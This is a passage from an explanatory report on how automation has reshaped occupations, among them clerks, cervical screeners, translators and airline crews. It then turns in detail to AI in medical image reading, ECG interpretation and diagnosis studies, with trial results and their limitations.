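|---|---|---|
| Jobs in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Jobs in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change in jobs | −32% | +175% |
| Hourly pay in 1980, adjusted for inflation | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018, adjusted for inflation | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change in pay | +39% | −13% |

The difference arose because computers took over the easier part of the accounting clerk's job and the harder part of the inventory clerk's. Accounting clerks still had to work out why the books didn't balance, which takes training, while inventory clerks still had to count, weigh and shelve the stock, which almost anyone can learn quickly.

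The outcome for accounting clerks was therefore like that for proofreaders, and the outcome for inventory clerks was like that for taxi drivers. Autor and Thompson derive both outcomes by assuming that each worker has to do all the tasks that remain in the job, and that someone who can do a hard task can also do an easier one, but not the reverse. Removing the hardest tasks therefore opens the job to people with less expertise. The same task can count as hard in one occupation and easy in another, so one program can have opposite effects on two jobs.

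The effect on employment is harder to predict when the easy tasks are automated. A large office could employ beginners who mostly entered figures and learned the rest from their seniors, even though in principle anyone who couldn't do the hardest task shouldn't have qualified for the job. Once software enters the figures, the office has less reason to hire them.

To see whether the pattern holds more widely, Autor and Thompson compared official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 and followed pay and employment in 303 American occupations. To avoid relying on their own opinion of each task, they counted a description as expert if it contained words that are rare in ordinary English and belong to a particular field. When occupations lost their less expert tasks, pay tended to rise and employment tended to fall. The opposite tended to happen when they lost expert tasks.

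Employment grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them, whatever the level of expertise. A job can therefore become open to more people and still employ fewer, if machines take over enough of its tasks. Autor and Thompson acknowledge another possible explanation for what happened to accounting clerks. Their model assumes that demand rises strongly when prices fall, but businesses may need only so much bookkeeping. If so, they would need fewer clerks as each one worked faster, even if plenty of people were qualified.

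### The people who screen cervical smears

Cytotechnologists have a job much closer to medicine. They examine cervical cells under a microscope, report the normal samples and pass suspicious ones to a pathologist. Around 2000, laboratories began to use imaging systems that select the parts of each slide most likely to contain abnormal cells, so that cytotechnologists don't have to search the whole slide.

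Kitchener and colleagues (2011) tested automation-assisted reading of cervical samples in a large English trial, *Automation-Assisted Versus Manual Reading of Cervical Cytology*. Screeners using the machines worked 60 to 80% faster but detected about 8% fewer of the precancerous changes that may need treatment. The researchers advised against using the machines for routine screening.

A different test removed most of the screeners' work in England. Nearly all cervical cancer results from infection with the human papillomavirus, and a laboratory machine can detect the virus without anyone looking at a cell. By the end of 2019, England had switched to testing samples for the virus first. Most samples do not contain it, and screeners now examine only those that do. Eight laboratories handle the whole country.

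Staff began to leave before the new test arrived. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Management of Health Screening* (2019) linked their departure to a backlog that approached 100,000 samples in 2018. The remaining slides are harder to read on average because they all come from women with the virus. In Autor and Thompson's model this should raise pay, but national scales set health service pay in England, so it would respond slowly. New screeners also have fewer ordinary slides to learn from.

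An exposure score for slide-reading measures whether a machine can read the slide. It would not have captured the important development in England, which was that most slides no longer needed reading.

### Translators and customer-support agents

Translation was one of the first professional tasks that neural networks did well enough for everyday use. In *Lost in Translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) compared American local labour markets between 2010 and 2023 and found that the number of translators grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They estimate that there would otherwise have been about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023. This is a correlation between places, and most of the data predate the chatbots that can now also translate.

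Translation software can translate a whole text, so customers who only want the gist no longer need a translator. People still pay translators for contracts, court documents and literature, where someone has to take responsibility for the wording or care about its style. Much of the other work is now correcting machine drafts. Most of this work doesn't require a licence, so translators compete with both the software and anyone who can edit its output.

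Generative AI has also assisted workers in customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents at a company that introduced a program to suggest replies during customer chats. Agents with the program resolved 15% more problems per hour. Beginners and weaker agents gained the most, while the best gained very little. The program had learned from past conversations and apparently passed on good agents' habits to new agents.

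In Autor and Thompson's terms, the program supplied some of the job's expertise, which should open the job to more people and hold down pay. The study can't confirm that, since it covered one firm rather than the labour market. The program was also far weaker than current models, which can hold many of these conversations alone. An employer that lets AI handle those conversations may not need the beginners whom the program helped.

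### Airline cockpits

Long-range airliners once carried a cockpit crew of five. On the Boeing Stratocruiser, the captain and first officer flew with a flight engineer, who monitored the aircraft's systems (Flight Safety Foundation, 2009). A navigator worked out the position with charts and a sextant, and a radio operator tuned the bulky radio equipment. Better instruments gradually replaced most of the three specialists' work, and the pilots took on the rest.

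The last of the three seats caused a long dispute. Manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, held that the right number of crew depended on the aircraft, according to *How Many Pilots*, a history by Komons, the FAA's official historian. Pilots' unions wanted a third crew member in jets designed for two. The President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement (1981) concluded that two people could safely fly the DC-9-80, a medium-sized jet, and two-person crews became the standard for new airliners.

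When crews shrank from five people to two, airlines needed two and a half times as many flights to employ the same number of people in cockpits. Air travel grew by much more than that, but the specialists' occupations still disappeared from airlines, and people who were not pilots lost a way into the cockpit. Airline pilots remain well paid, but union contracts and the cost of training also affect their pay, so it's hard to say how much of it is due to the smaller crew.

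Autopilots already do much of the flying in the cruise, the long middle part of a flight, and manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot rest during it while the other stays at the controls. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned research on the idea and concluded that, with current cockpits, nobody can sufficiently demonstrate that it would be as safe as having two pilots at work. The pilot on duty might fall ill or doze off, and the resting pilot would need time to become fully alert after waking. Nobody would cross-check the actions of the pilot on duty while the other rested, and toilet breaks would also be a problem.

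None of these problems arises because the automation does a flying task badly. A navigator had a separate task that a machine could take over, but the second pilot can do the same tasks as the first and is there largely to catch mistakes and to replace a colleague who can't continue. The third condition for handing over a task, that exceptions are easy to pass on, is also very hard to meet in the air, because an aircraft can't wait while someone wakes up and works out what has gone wrong.

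EASA has not permanently ruled out smaller crews. It is concentrating on better technology for two-pilot cockpits, which might later support other arrangements. *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (Goytia, 2025) reports that the agency had originally planned to decide by 2027. ALPA, the American pilots' union, warned in its *RCO Update* (2025) that the pressure for single-pilot flight had not ended. The ITF, an international federation of transport unions, announced in *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* (December 2026) that it had joined the campaign against single-pilot flight. The unions have jobs to protect, but EASA reached its conclusion through its own research project.

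Comoglio (2026) reports in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500* that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) ended a 40-year-old single-pilot exemption that affected about 1,250 business jets. The agency cited safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with the old rules, according to Godlewski (2026) in *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*. A safety case that depends on conditions is weaker when people don't follow them, which also matters for AI that is permitted to treat only certain patients.

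### Where physicians resemble these workers

Few physicians have a job as narrow as a telephone operator's. The nearest are doctors who read one kind of image all day, like the radiologists at iKang, the Chinese check-up company. But all physicians, like the operators who were working when the switches arrived, have already put years into their occupation. Changing specialty would be much harder for a fifty-year-old specialist than for a medical student. Errors are also more serious in medicine, since a caller who reached a wrong number could simply dial again. And AT&T could decide to automate for most of the country, whereas in medicine thousands of hospitals, clinics and insurers would have to decide.

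As with bank branches before 2010, there may be plenty of unmet demand for medical care. If AI let each doctor see more patients, shorter waits might bring in people who now go without. Cheaper visits wouldn't necessarily do the same, because insurers or the state pay most of the bill in rich countries and may keep the saving. The tellers' later history is a more worrying precedent for doctors. A program that helps in the clinic could increase the number of visits for years, until patients have a program at home that makes many of the visits unnecessary.

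Physicians resemble both kinds of clerk, since AI could take over both their paperwork and some of their expert judgement. The comparison with inventory clerks is weaker, because licensing would keep less-trained people out of medicine even if the work became easier.

The cytotechnologists worked under much the same medical rules as doctors, and the virus test shows that a task can disappear because researchers find another way to answer the same question. A blood test that reliably ruled out a disease would reduce the demand for scans no matter who reads them. Physicians are less vulnerable to any one test being replaced, because few of them depend on a single test. They can also move to other work under the same licence, which cytotechnologists can't do.

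Patients can already accept a free answer from a machine, as many translation customers do, but they may find its mistakes harder to notice. Readers can often tell that a translation is clumsy, while a patient may have no way of knowing that a fluent explanation of a headache is wrong. Medical errors can also take longer to surface, since a missed cancer may not show for years, whereas a customer who gets bad advice from a support agent will often be back in touch the same day.

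Pilots resemble physicians most closely in their licences, long training and responsibility for rare emergencies. But most outpatient doctors work alone, so medicine generally has no equivalent of the second pilot whom regulators are reluctant to remove. The standard for comparison also differs. EASA asks whether one pilot would be as safe as two, and if not, the flight can still leave with two. Many patients who can't get an AI consultation would not see a doctor that day either, so a program somewhat worse than a good physician could still give them better care than they would otherwise receive.

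## Reading medical images and heart traces

Reading scans is the physician's task that looks most like the work machines took over in other occupations. The radiologist often never meets the patient. Researchers have run some of the largest trials of clinical AI on scan reading, and some countries now let a program report certain images without a doctor looking at them.

### From scan to signed report

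Suppose a family doctor sends a 62-year-old smoker with a cough for a CT scan of the chest. The radiologist looks through several hundred cross-sections and finds a small nodule in the right lung (detection). It is 8 millimetres across (measurement), up from 5 millimetres on a scan two years ago (comparison). A growing nodule in a smoker is more likely to be cancer than an old scar (interpretation), so the radiologist recommends a biopsy or a further scan (advice to the treating doctor). By signing the report, the radiologist takes responsibility for all five steps.

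AI is most established in detection. Developers train a neural network on a large collection of images that radiologists have labelled. Given a new image, the network returns a probability for each finding it covers and usually marks the suspicious area. The manufacturer or hospital chooses the threshold above which the program flags a patient. A low threshold gives high *sensitivity*, the share of diseased patients whom the program flags, but low *specificity*, the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag.

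To measure a nodule, software labels every point of the scan as nodule or not nodule and adds up the volume. Volume shows growth more clearly than diameter does. A nodule that grows from 5 to 8 millimetres across has roughly quadrupled in volume, since (8/5)³ ≈ 4.1. Some programs also compare scans over time. The mammography software of Vara (2026), a Berlin company, analyses up to three earlier rounds of a woman's images.

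Interpretation and advice depend more on facts outside the image. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the chest X-ray is normal.

Newer programs attempt all of this at once by drafting the report. They combine a neural network for images with a language model that has learned from past reports, so one program can mention many different findings. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes one such program in use at a hospital. The hospital's network sends it the X-ray and a short patient history, and about three seconds later a radiologist has a draft to edit. The program takes over writing the first draft, which junior doctors there normally do before senior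 doctors check and sign the report.

AI-drafted reports are almost as good as radiologists' own, at least for chest X-rays. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* summarises a large study in which reviewers accepted 70.5% of the AI's reports and 73.3% of the radiologists'. They found missed abnormalities in 18.5% of the AI's reports and 17.8% of the radiologists'. ReachMD's *Clinical Validation Of Generative AI For Chest Radiograph Reporting* (2026) describes another comparison, in which AI reports were about as acceptable as radiologists' reports but less often fit to send without changes. Most of the chest radiologists surveyed did not trust the AI reports to replace a radiologist's.

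An AI-drafted report saves a radiologist only part of the work, because someone still has to check it. AuntMinnie's *AI model saves time in live radiology clinical practice setting* describes an institution that gave its radiologists drafts for all plain X-rays between November 2023 and April 2024. They finished their reports about 15% faster.

### One reader instead of two

Breast screening is an unusually good opportunity for AI because most European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which mammograms need both. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to either standard double reading or reading with AI. The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist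 read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round, either because screening missed them or because they grew quickly afterwards. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The researchers had decided in advance to call the AI method no worse if the ratio of the two rates was very unlikely to exceed 1.20. The ratio was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so AI-supported reading met that standard, but this doesn't establish that it reduces interval cancers. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, and specificity was 98.5% in both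 groups.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* also reports that, with AI, radiologists did 44% less reading and screening detected 29% more cancers. The numbers of interval cancers (82 with AI and 93 without) and the two sensitivities imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Screening with AI therefore found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Many of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have harmed the woman. Longer follow-up is needed to tell how many belong to each group.

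The 44% saving is also close to the limit for this method, because the work can fall by at most half if one radiologist still reads every mammogram. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, the same rule would save nothing. Larger savings would require a screening programme to leave some mammograms unread by a radiologist.

### Images that no clinician reads

Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes a Spanish study of 31,301 women in which software declared low-risk mammograms normal and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The radiologists' workload fell by 63.6%. The number of cancers found rose from 6.3 to 7.3 per 1,000 women, and the share of women called back for more tests rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, or seven more women called back for each additional cancer.

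In September 2026 Vara received the first European certificate (a CE mark) for a program that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist. A second system tracks the program's performance at each site and returns the site to full human reading if performance drifts. The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* points out a gap in the evidence: the large German study that Vara cites found 17.6% more cancers with AI, but radiologists still read the mammograms and chose when to use the software. The certificate does not require screening programmes to adopt the method. Adoption will depend on national guidelines, and Vara does not expect programmes to switch at once.

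**Chest X-rays.** The Lithuanian company Oxipit already had a European certificate for reporting chest X-rays with no abnormality. The newest large test of the idea, reported in *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026), used a different product. The program ran for a year at five hospital sites of Britain's National Health Service (NHS), but its output did not affect care. It classified 12,422 of 63,083 X-rays as normal. Expert reviewers found 31 clinically significant misses.

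Storey and colleagues put the rate of such misses at 0.05% of all the X-rays, about one in 2,000. But radiologists would still have read four-fifths of those X-rays. Among the fifth that could have gone unread, the rate was one in 400. Whether this is acceptable depends on how often radiologists make equally serious mistakes and how long patients wait for a radiologist's reading.

The saving is also modest. Nash and colleagues say that chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging. If AI reported a fifth of them, radiologists would have 8% fewer images to report, but their work would fall by less than 8% because a normal chest X-ray takes much less time to read than a CT scan. British hospitals can't do this because radiation rules require a human to sign the report. Data-protection law would probably also require an opt-out for patients. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite,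 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous use.

**Skin lesions.** Dermatology has gone further in England. When a family doctor suspects skin cancer, a photographer or nurse takes close-up pictures with a phone and a magnifying lens, and a program named DERM classifies the lesion. If the result is benign, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist's review. DERM holds a European certificate in the highest risk class, and NICE, the body that advises the NHS on treatments, has recommended its use for a three-year period while hospitals collect more evidence. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* advises hospitals to have a clinician check every result at first. For patients with black or brown skin, it advises keeping that check for all three years, because DERM has assessed fewer cancers in these groups.

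*NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that 25 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, already use DERM, and another 18 were due to start in autumn 2026. Not all of them let it discharge patients on its own. The manufacturer says DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and is right 99.5% of the time when it rules cancer out.

Independent figures are less favourable. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions at a hospital in north-west England where dermatologists reviewed every discharge the program proposed. Among biopsied lesions, the program had flagged 95.3% of the cancers, while the dermatologists had made cancer their leading diagnosis for 88.5% of them. The comparison is a little unfair to the dermatologists,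 because they had been suspicious enough of these lesions to order the biopsies. The program's specificity was 21%, compared with 61% for the dermatologists.

The reviewers also found four cancers among lesions that the program had called benign. They had checked 311 lesions with an AI diagnosis, so the program missed a cancer in roughly one in 80, compared with the manufacturer's figure of one in 200. Four cases are too few to prove that figure wrong, and three of the four were basal cell carcinomas, which rarely spread. Earnshaw and colleagues still consider it premature to remove the human check. Another 208 lesions went to a dermatologist because the program couldn't use the picture.

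**Diabetic eye disease.** Diabetes can damage the retina before the patient notices anything, so people with diabetes need regular eye photographs. In April 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices, authorised IDx-DR to read these photographs in primary care. It was the first AI in any field of medicine allowed to make a diagnosis alone. Its main trial, by Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) in ten primary care offices, found a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%. A rival program, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 81% in a pooled analysis of 17 studies, according to Eyes On Eyecare (2025).

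Almost three years after these programs got their own billing code, American clinics were barely using them. Medical Dialogues describes a study of records from 62 healthcare organisations with nearly 5 million diabetic patients. By the end of 2023, clinics had used the code for 3,440 of those patients, fewer than one in 1,000. Use has probably grown since. Retinal Physician's *DR Screening Integrated Into Epic EMR* covers the wider rollout of a program that clinics can order from within a common electronic record system and that gives a result in under a minute.

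The way costs and savings are divided may partly explain what held back AI screening for diabetic retinopathy, since accuracy and the law were evidently not the obstacle. *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Atta, 2026) reports that AI screening cut the cost of each diagnosed case by about 52%, but most of the saving went to patients and their carers, who made fewer trips. The clinic pays for the camera. England solved much the same problem without AI. Its national programme screened 2.2 million people in 2017–18, with an uptake of 82.7%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Eye specialists there had handed the reading of photographs to trained graders, most of whom are not doctors, before a machine could do it.

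### The heart trace that a doctor still signs

Unlike retinal programs, which have legal permission but few users, programs that read electrocardiograms (ECGs) are widely used. An ECG records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Researchers began programming computers to read ECGs in the late 1950s, and for decades most ECG machines have printed a reading on the trace before any doctor sees it. The program finds each heartbeat, measures the height of the waves and the intervals between them, and applies rules to name the rhythm and any signs of disease. Professional guidelines still call for a physician to confirm the result.

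*The Diagnostic Performance of Computer Programs for the Interpretation of Electrocardiograms* (Willems et al., 1991) compared nine programs with eight cardiologists on 1,220 heart traces. Other evidence, such as scans of the heart, had already established each patient's condition. The typical program was right for 69.7% of the traces and the typical cardiologist for 76.3%, although the best programs nearly matched the best cardiologists.

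Physician review catches many of the computer's errors in reading heart traces, but not all. Bogun and colleagues (2004), in *Misdiagnosis of Atrial Fibrillation and Its Clinical Consequences*, checked 2,298 traces on which a computer had diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that can lead to a stroke. The computer was wrong on 19% of them. For about a quarter of the patients affected, the physician who ordered the test did not correct the error, and 39 patients received inappropriate drugs.

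ECG programs have improved since. *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports* (Blake, 2026) describes Queen of Hearts, the first AI tool with FDA authorisation to detect a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. But doctors still countersign the readings. This takes only seconds on a normal trace, insurers pay for it, and a wrong reading can lead to treatment the same day. Automation removed most of the labour, but doctors remain responsible for the reading. No large occupation depended on reading ECGs, so nobody noticed much effect on jobs.

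Machines act alone on heart traces when no doctor is available. An automated defibrillator, the kind found in stations and airports, analyses a collapsed person's heart rhythm to determine whether a shock could help. Because this task is narrow and the person will probably die without a shock, the machine has to meet a much lower standard than a cardiologist.

### Which readings meet the hand-over conditions

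| | Input arrives without a doctor | Errors detectable and limited | Exceptions cheap to pass on | Someone can lawfully answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal photographs | Yes | Mostly: damage is usually slow and screening is repeated | Yes | Yes, in the US since 2018 |
| Normal mammograms | Yes | Partly: a missed cancer may take years to appear | Yes | Yes, in the EU since 2026, if national guidelines agree |
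| Normal chest X-rays | Yes | Partly: nobody looks at the image again | Yes | In the EU, but not in Britain |
| Benign skin lesions | Yes | Partly: patients can watch the lesion themselves | Yes | Yes, in England, with conditions |
| Routine ECGs | Yes | Often not: treatment may follow at once | Yes | Usually only a physician |

When software rejects an image, a radiologist reads it just as he or she would have without the software, so the only loss is the software's price. That makes image reading a weaker bundle of tasks than most clinical work. The rejected images are harder on average, though. Nash and colleagues worry that radiologists who see only abnormal scans would tire faster and become less sure of what normal looks like, and that trainees would never learn it.

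Errors are the main difficulty. Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of the images that AI reports as normal. At the miss rate in the British chest X-ray trial, radiologists re-reading a 5% sample would check about 620 images a year and find one or two of the 31 serious misses. This audit can show that a program has become much worse, but it does little for patients whose cancer the program missed.

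Programs behave differently in new places. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography program on 115,973 past British mammograms. The program found 54.1% of cancers, including those that appeared later, while the first human reader found 43.7%. When researchers then ran it on new patients at 12 sites, they had to reset its threshold because the new images differed from the old ones. So a hospital can't rely on published accuracy alone, and somebody has to keep measuring how accurate the program is there.

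### What happened to radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind these programs, told a Toronto conference in 2016, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. American students who chose radiology anyway finished their training in the early 2020s, when there was a shortage of radiologists.

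The Neiman Health Policy Institute counted about 31,000 American radiologists in Medicare data in 2014 and 36,000 in 2023. Works in Progress reports that training programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025 and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. The average radiologist earned $520,000, 48% more than in 2015. Consumer prices rose by more than a third over the same years, so the real increase was about a tenth. Nash and colleagues report that Britain has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs and cite a projected shortfall of 40% by 2028. About 330,000 X-rays there had waited more than 30 days for a report.

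Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly. He said he had meant only image analysis, and he thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. The mammography results support him fairly well on accuracy alone. His advice about training was still bad, and there are several explanations.

One reason radiologists still have jobs is that they do much besides interpret images. In a study that Works in Progress cites, they spent only 36% of their time on interpretation. But this doesn't explain why the profession grew, because if AI did all the interpretation and the number of scans stayed the same, hospitals would need about a third fewer radiologists.

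Growing demand explains more. Smith-Bindman and colleagues (2025) estimate that Americans had 93 million CT examinations in 2023, about 30% more than in 2007. Imaging also grew when hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s. Radiologists read much faster, and imaging per insured American rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, according to Works in Progress. Scanners improved too, so faster reading can't explain the whole increase. The job cuts at iKang, a Chinese check-up company, also fit the demand explanation, because its number of scans was largely fixed.

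Regulation is only part of the explanation. It matters in Britain, where the law requires a human signature, but American clinics made little use of the retinal programs they were allowed to buy.

The last explanation is that each program covered only a few findings. If software looks for one kind of bleeding on a brain scan, the radiologist still has to look for everything else and saves almost no time. General-purpose models weaken this explanation the most. In September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software that is built on such a model and detects lung nodules, collapsed lungs and several other abnormalities (Hall, 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). *Aidoc wins breakthrough nod for AI that reads chest X-rays* (Reuter, 2026) describes a program under development that drafts reports covering more than 100 findings. The FDA has given it "breakthrough"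 status, which speeds up review but is not permission to sell. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026) announces the same status for another report-drafting program.

These models can also do some of the interpretation and advising, especially if they can read the patient's record, so radiologists' other tasks protect them from automation somewhat less than before. The models don't take biopsies or change the law on signatures.

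Growing demand for scans has done the most to protect radiologists' jobs so far, but it may not keep pace with faster reading. At the 2007–2023 growth rate, the number of American CT scans would take about 40 years to double, while iKang's radiologists halved their reading time within about four years. Shortages of radiologists like Britain's would absorb some of the extra capacity, and faster, cheaper reading might lead doctors to order more scans. But if software that covers most findings spreads nearly as fast as it did at iKang, the growth in radiologists' jobs since 2016 is a poor guide to the next ten years.

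## Taking a history and making a diagnosis

A radiologist receives a chest X-ray as a complete image, but most other diagnoses begin with a person who feels unwell and doesn't know which details matter. Someone has to draw out those details before a doctor or a program can interpret them, and AI's performance has varied greatly depending on who drew them out.

### From complaint to diagnosis

Suppose a 52-year-old woman contacts her doctor after three days of shortness of breath. The doctor asks how it started and whether she has travelled (deciding what to ask), and she mentions a long flight. The doctor listens to her chest, measures the oxygen in her blood and notices that one calf is swollen (examining). A blood clot in the lung now seems the most likely cause, ahead of pneumonia and heart failure. Doctors call such a ranked list a *differential diagnosis*. The doctor then orders a blood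 test for clotting (choosing tests) and reorders the list based on the result (revising). Someone also has to decide how soon she needs care, and a receptionist or nurse often does this before any doctor has heard about her.

Revising the probability of a diagnosis is partly arithmetic. Suppose 20 of every 100 patients like her have a clot. The blood test comes back negative for 1 of those 20, and for 40 of the 80 who have no clot. Only 1 of the 41 patients with a negative test has a clot, so a negative result lowers her risk from 20% to about 2.4%. A computer can do this easily. The hard part is estimating the initial 20%, which depends on the flight and the swollen calf.

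### Second opinions from other people's notes

In one of the most widely reported tests, the AI diagnosed patients from written notes, without questioning or examining them. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, randomly selected patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a teaching hospital in Boston. They gave OpenAI's model o1 and two experienced internists who had never met the patients the same notes, written by staff at three stages. The stages were the first assessment by a nurse, the assessment by an emergency doctor, and admission to a ward or intensive care. The model and the internists each listed up to five diagnoses, and two other physicians scored the lists without knowing who had produced them. For more than four-fifths of the lists, these reviewers said they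 couldn't tell whether the source was the model or a doctor.

*Science* published the final version in April 2026, with 76 patients. At the first stage, according to the medical reference service epocrates, the model's list contained the right diagnosis or something very close for 67.1% of patients (51), compared with 50.0% (38) and 55.3% (42) for the two doctors. The lead shrank as the notes grew longer. In the earlier version, which had 79 patients, o1 was right about only three more patients than the better doctor by the time of admission.

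The notes already contained other clinicians' judgments. At the first stage, a nurse had recorded the main complaint, the vital signs and a presumptive diagnosis. By admission, the file included the treating doctors' assessment and plan. The comparison doctors had the same notes, so the test was fair to them, but it measured second opinions rather than first ones. It also included only patients ill enough to be admitted, so it couldn't show how the model would handle patients who should be sent home. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues add that emergency doctors often care less about the exact diagnosis than about urgency and immediate treatment.

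They also gave 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, three months before o1. The model listed the right diagnosis in 78.3% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. Its training data might have included some of these cases, but it did almost as well on those published after that data ended. On five cases about how to manage a patient, its median score was 86% of the available points, compared with 34% for physicians using their normal resources.

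The paper overstates its results by describing the model as superhuman in every experiment. The model's lead over doctors on six older diagnostic cases was not statistically significant, and it was not significantly better at naming the dangerous conditions that a doctor must not miss.

Written cases leave out much of the work of diagnosis. A breathless woman might start with her sore knee, complain about her sister and mention a recent flight only as she puts her coat on. Whoever writes up her case will probably begin with the breathlessness and the flight and leave out the sister. The writer often knows the diagnosis by then, and even an honest summary emphasizes the findings that turned out to matter. Giving the summary to a doctor and a program is a fair test of how well they interpret it, but it doesn't show which of them would have learned about the flight.

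Arjun Manrai, a senior author of the study, did not think the results meant that AI replaces doctors. He pointed out in Harvard Magazine's *AI Outperforms Doctors in Emergency Room Tasks, New Harvard Study Shows* that the model worked only from text, while doctors also listen to patients and look at images and heart traces.

### Choosing questions and tests

In a harder test, the AI has to gather the information itself. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, turned 304 difficult cases from the same journal into step-by-step exercises. The doctor or program starts with two or three sentences about the patient, then asks questions, orders tests and finally commits to one diagnosis. A separate language model, called the gatekeeper, has the whole case and reveals a finding only on request. If the published case doesn't include a result,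 the gatekeeper generates a plausible one, because "not available" would hint that the request was irrelevant. Each test adds its price to the bill, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit.

Microsoft's diagnostic orchestrator has one language model play five doctors. The first keeps the ranked list of diagnoses, the second picks tests, the third argues against the leading diagnosis, the fourth objects to expensive tests, and the last checks the others' work for consistency. The main results came from running the orchestrator with OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025.

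| | Correct diagnoses | Average bill per case |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with a budget | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| Orchestrator at its most accurate | 85.5% | $7,184 |

On its own, o3 was far more accurate than the doctors but spent more than two and a half times as much. The orchestrator removed most of the extra spending without losing accuracy. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. o3 alone suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The orchestrator asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests and made the correct diagnosis for $795. But the gatekeeper always answers truthfully, and a real patient might have denied drinking it.

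All 21 doctors in this comparison were generalists, 17 of them in primary care, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to specialists. They could not use search engines, language models or other online medical sources, because the answers had been published online. They attempted only the 56 most recent cases, while the AI figures in the table cover all 304, although the AI did at least as well on the recent ones. "Four times as accurate as physicians" is therefore a poor estimate of the difference in an ordinary clinic. But these conditions probably don't explain the whole difference, because the best doctor reached only 41%, and a doctor with a search engine would still find it hard to recognise a disease they had never seen.

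A more serious limitation is that every patient in the exercise was ill. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 people who see a doctor about a headache have a dangerous cause. A program that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags a tenth of the other 990 raises 99 false alarms, or 11 for each case it catches. An exercise without healthy patients can't measure the rate of false alarms, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge.

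MIRA, an AI agent from Dresden and Heidelberg, works inside a simulated hospital record system, where it can order tests, prescribe and admit patients. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes the study, which *Nature* published in June 2026. The researchers recreated more than 500 real emergency cases from hospital records. A second AI played the patient, answering from the documented history. MIRA and the doctors it was compared with chose from the same set of about 85,000 possible actions.

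MIRA correctly diagnosed 87.8% of the 311 cases that both it and the doctors attempted, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. Four experienced specialists got 78.1% right, and a mixed group of specialists and doctors in training got 71.1%. MIRA uses GPT-4o and o1-preview, both from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

Much of MIRA's lead may have come from ordering more tests. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, an outside expert quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), notes that MIRA ordered about twice as many blood tests as the doctors. Its advantage came mostly from conditions with clear test results, such as appendicitis, where it was right 98.6% of the time. For pneumonia it scored 72.4%, and the doctors also struggled. Blood tests are cheap, so ordering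 more may well be sensible, but a hospital could get part of that benefit by telling its doctors to order more.

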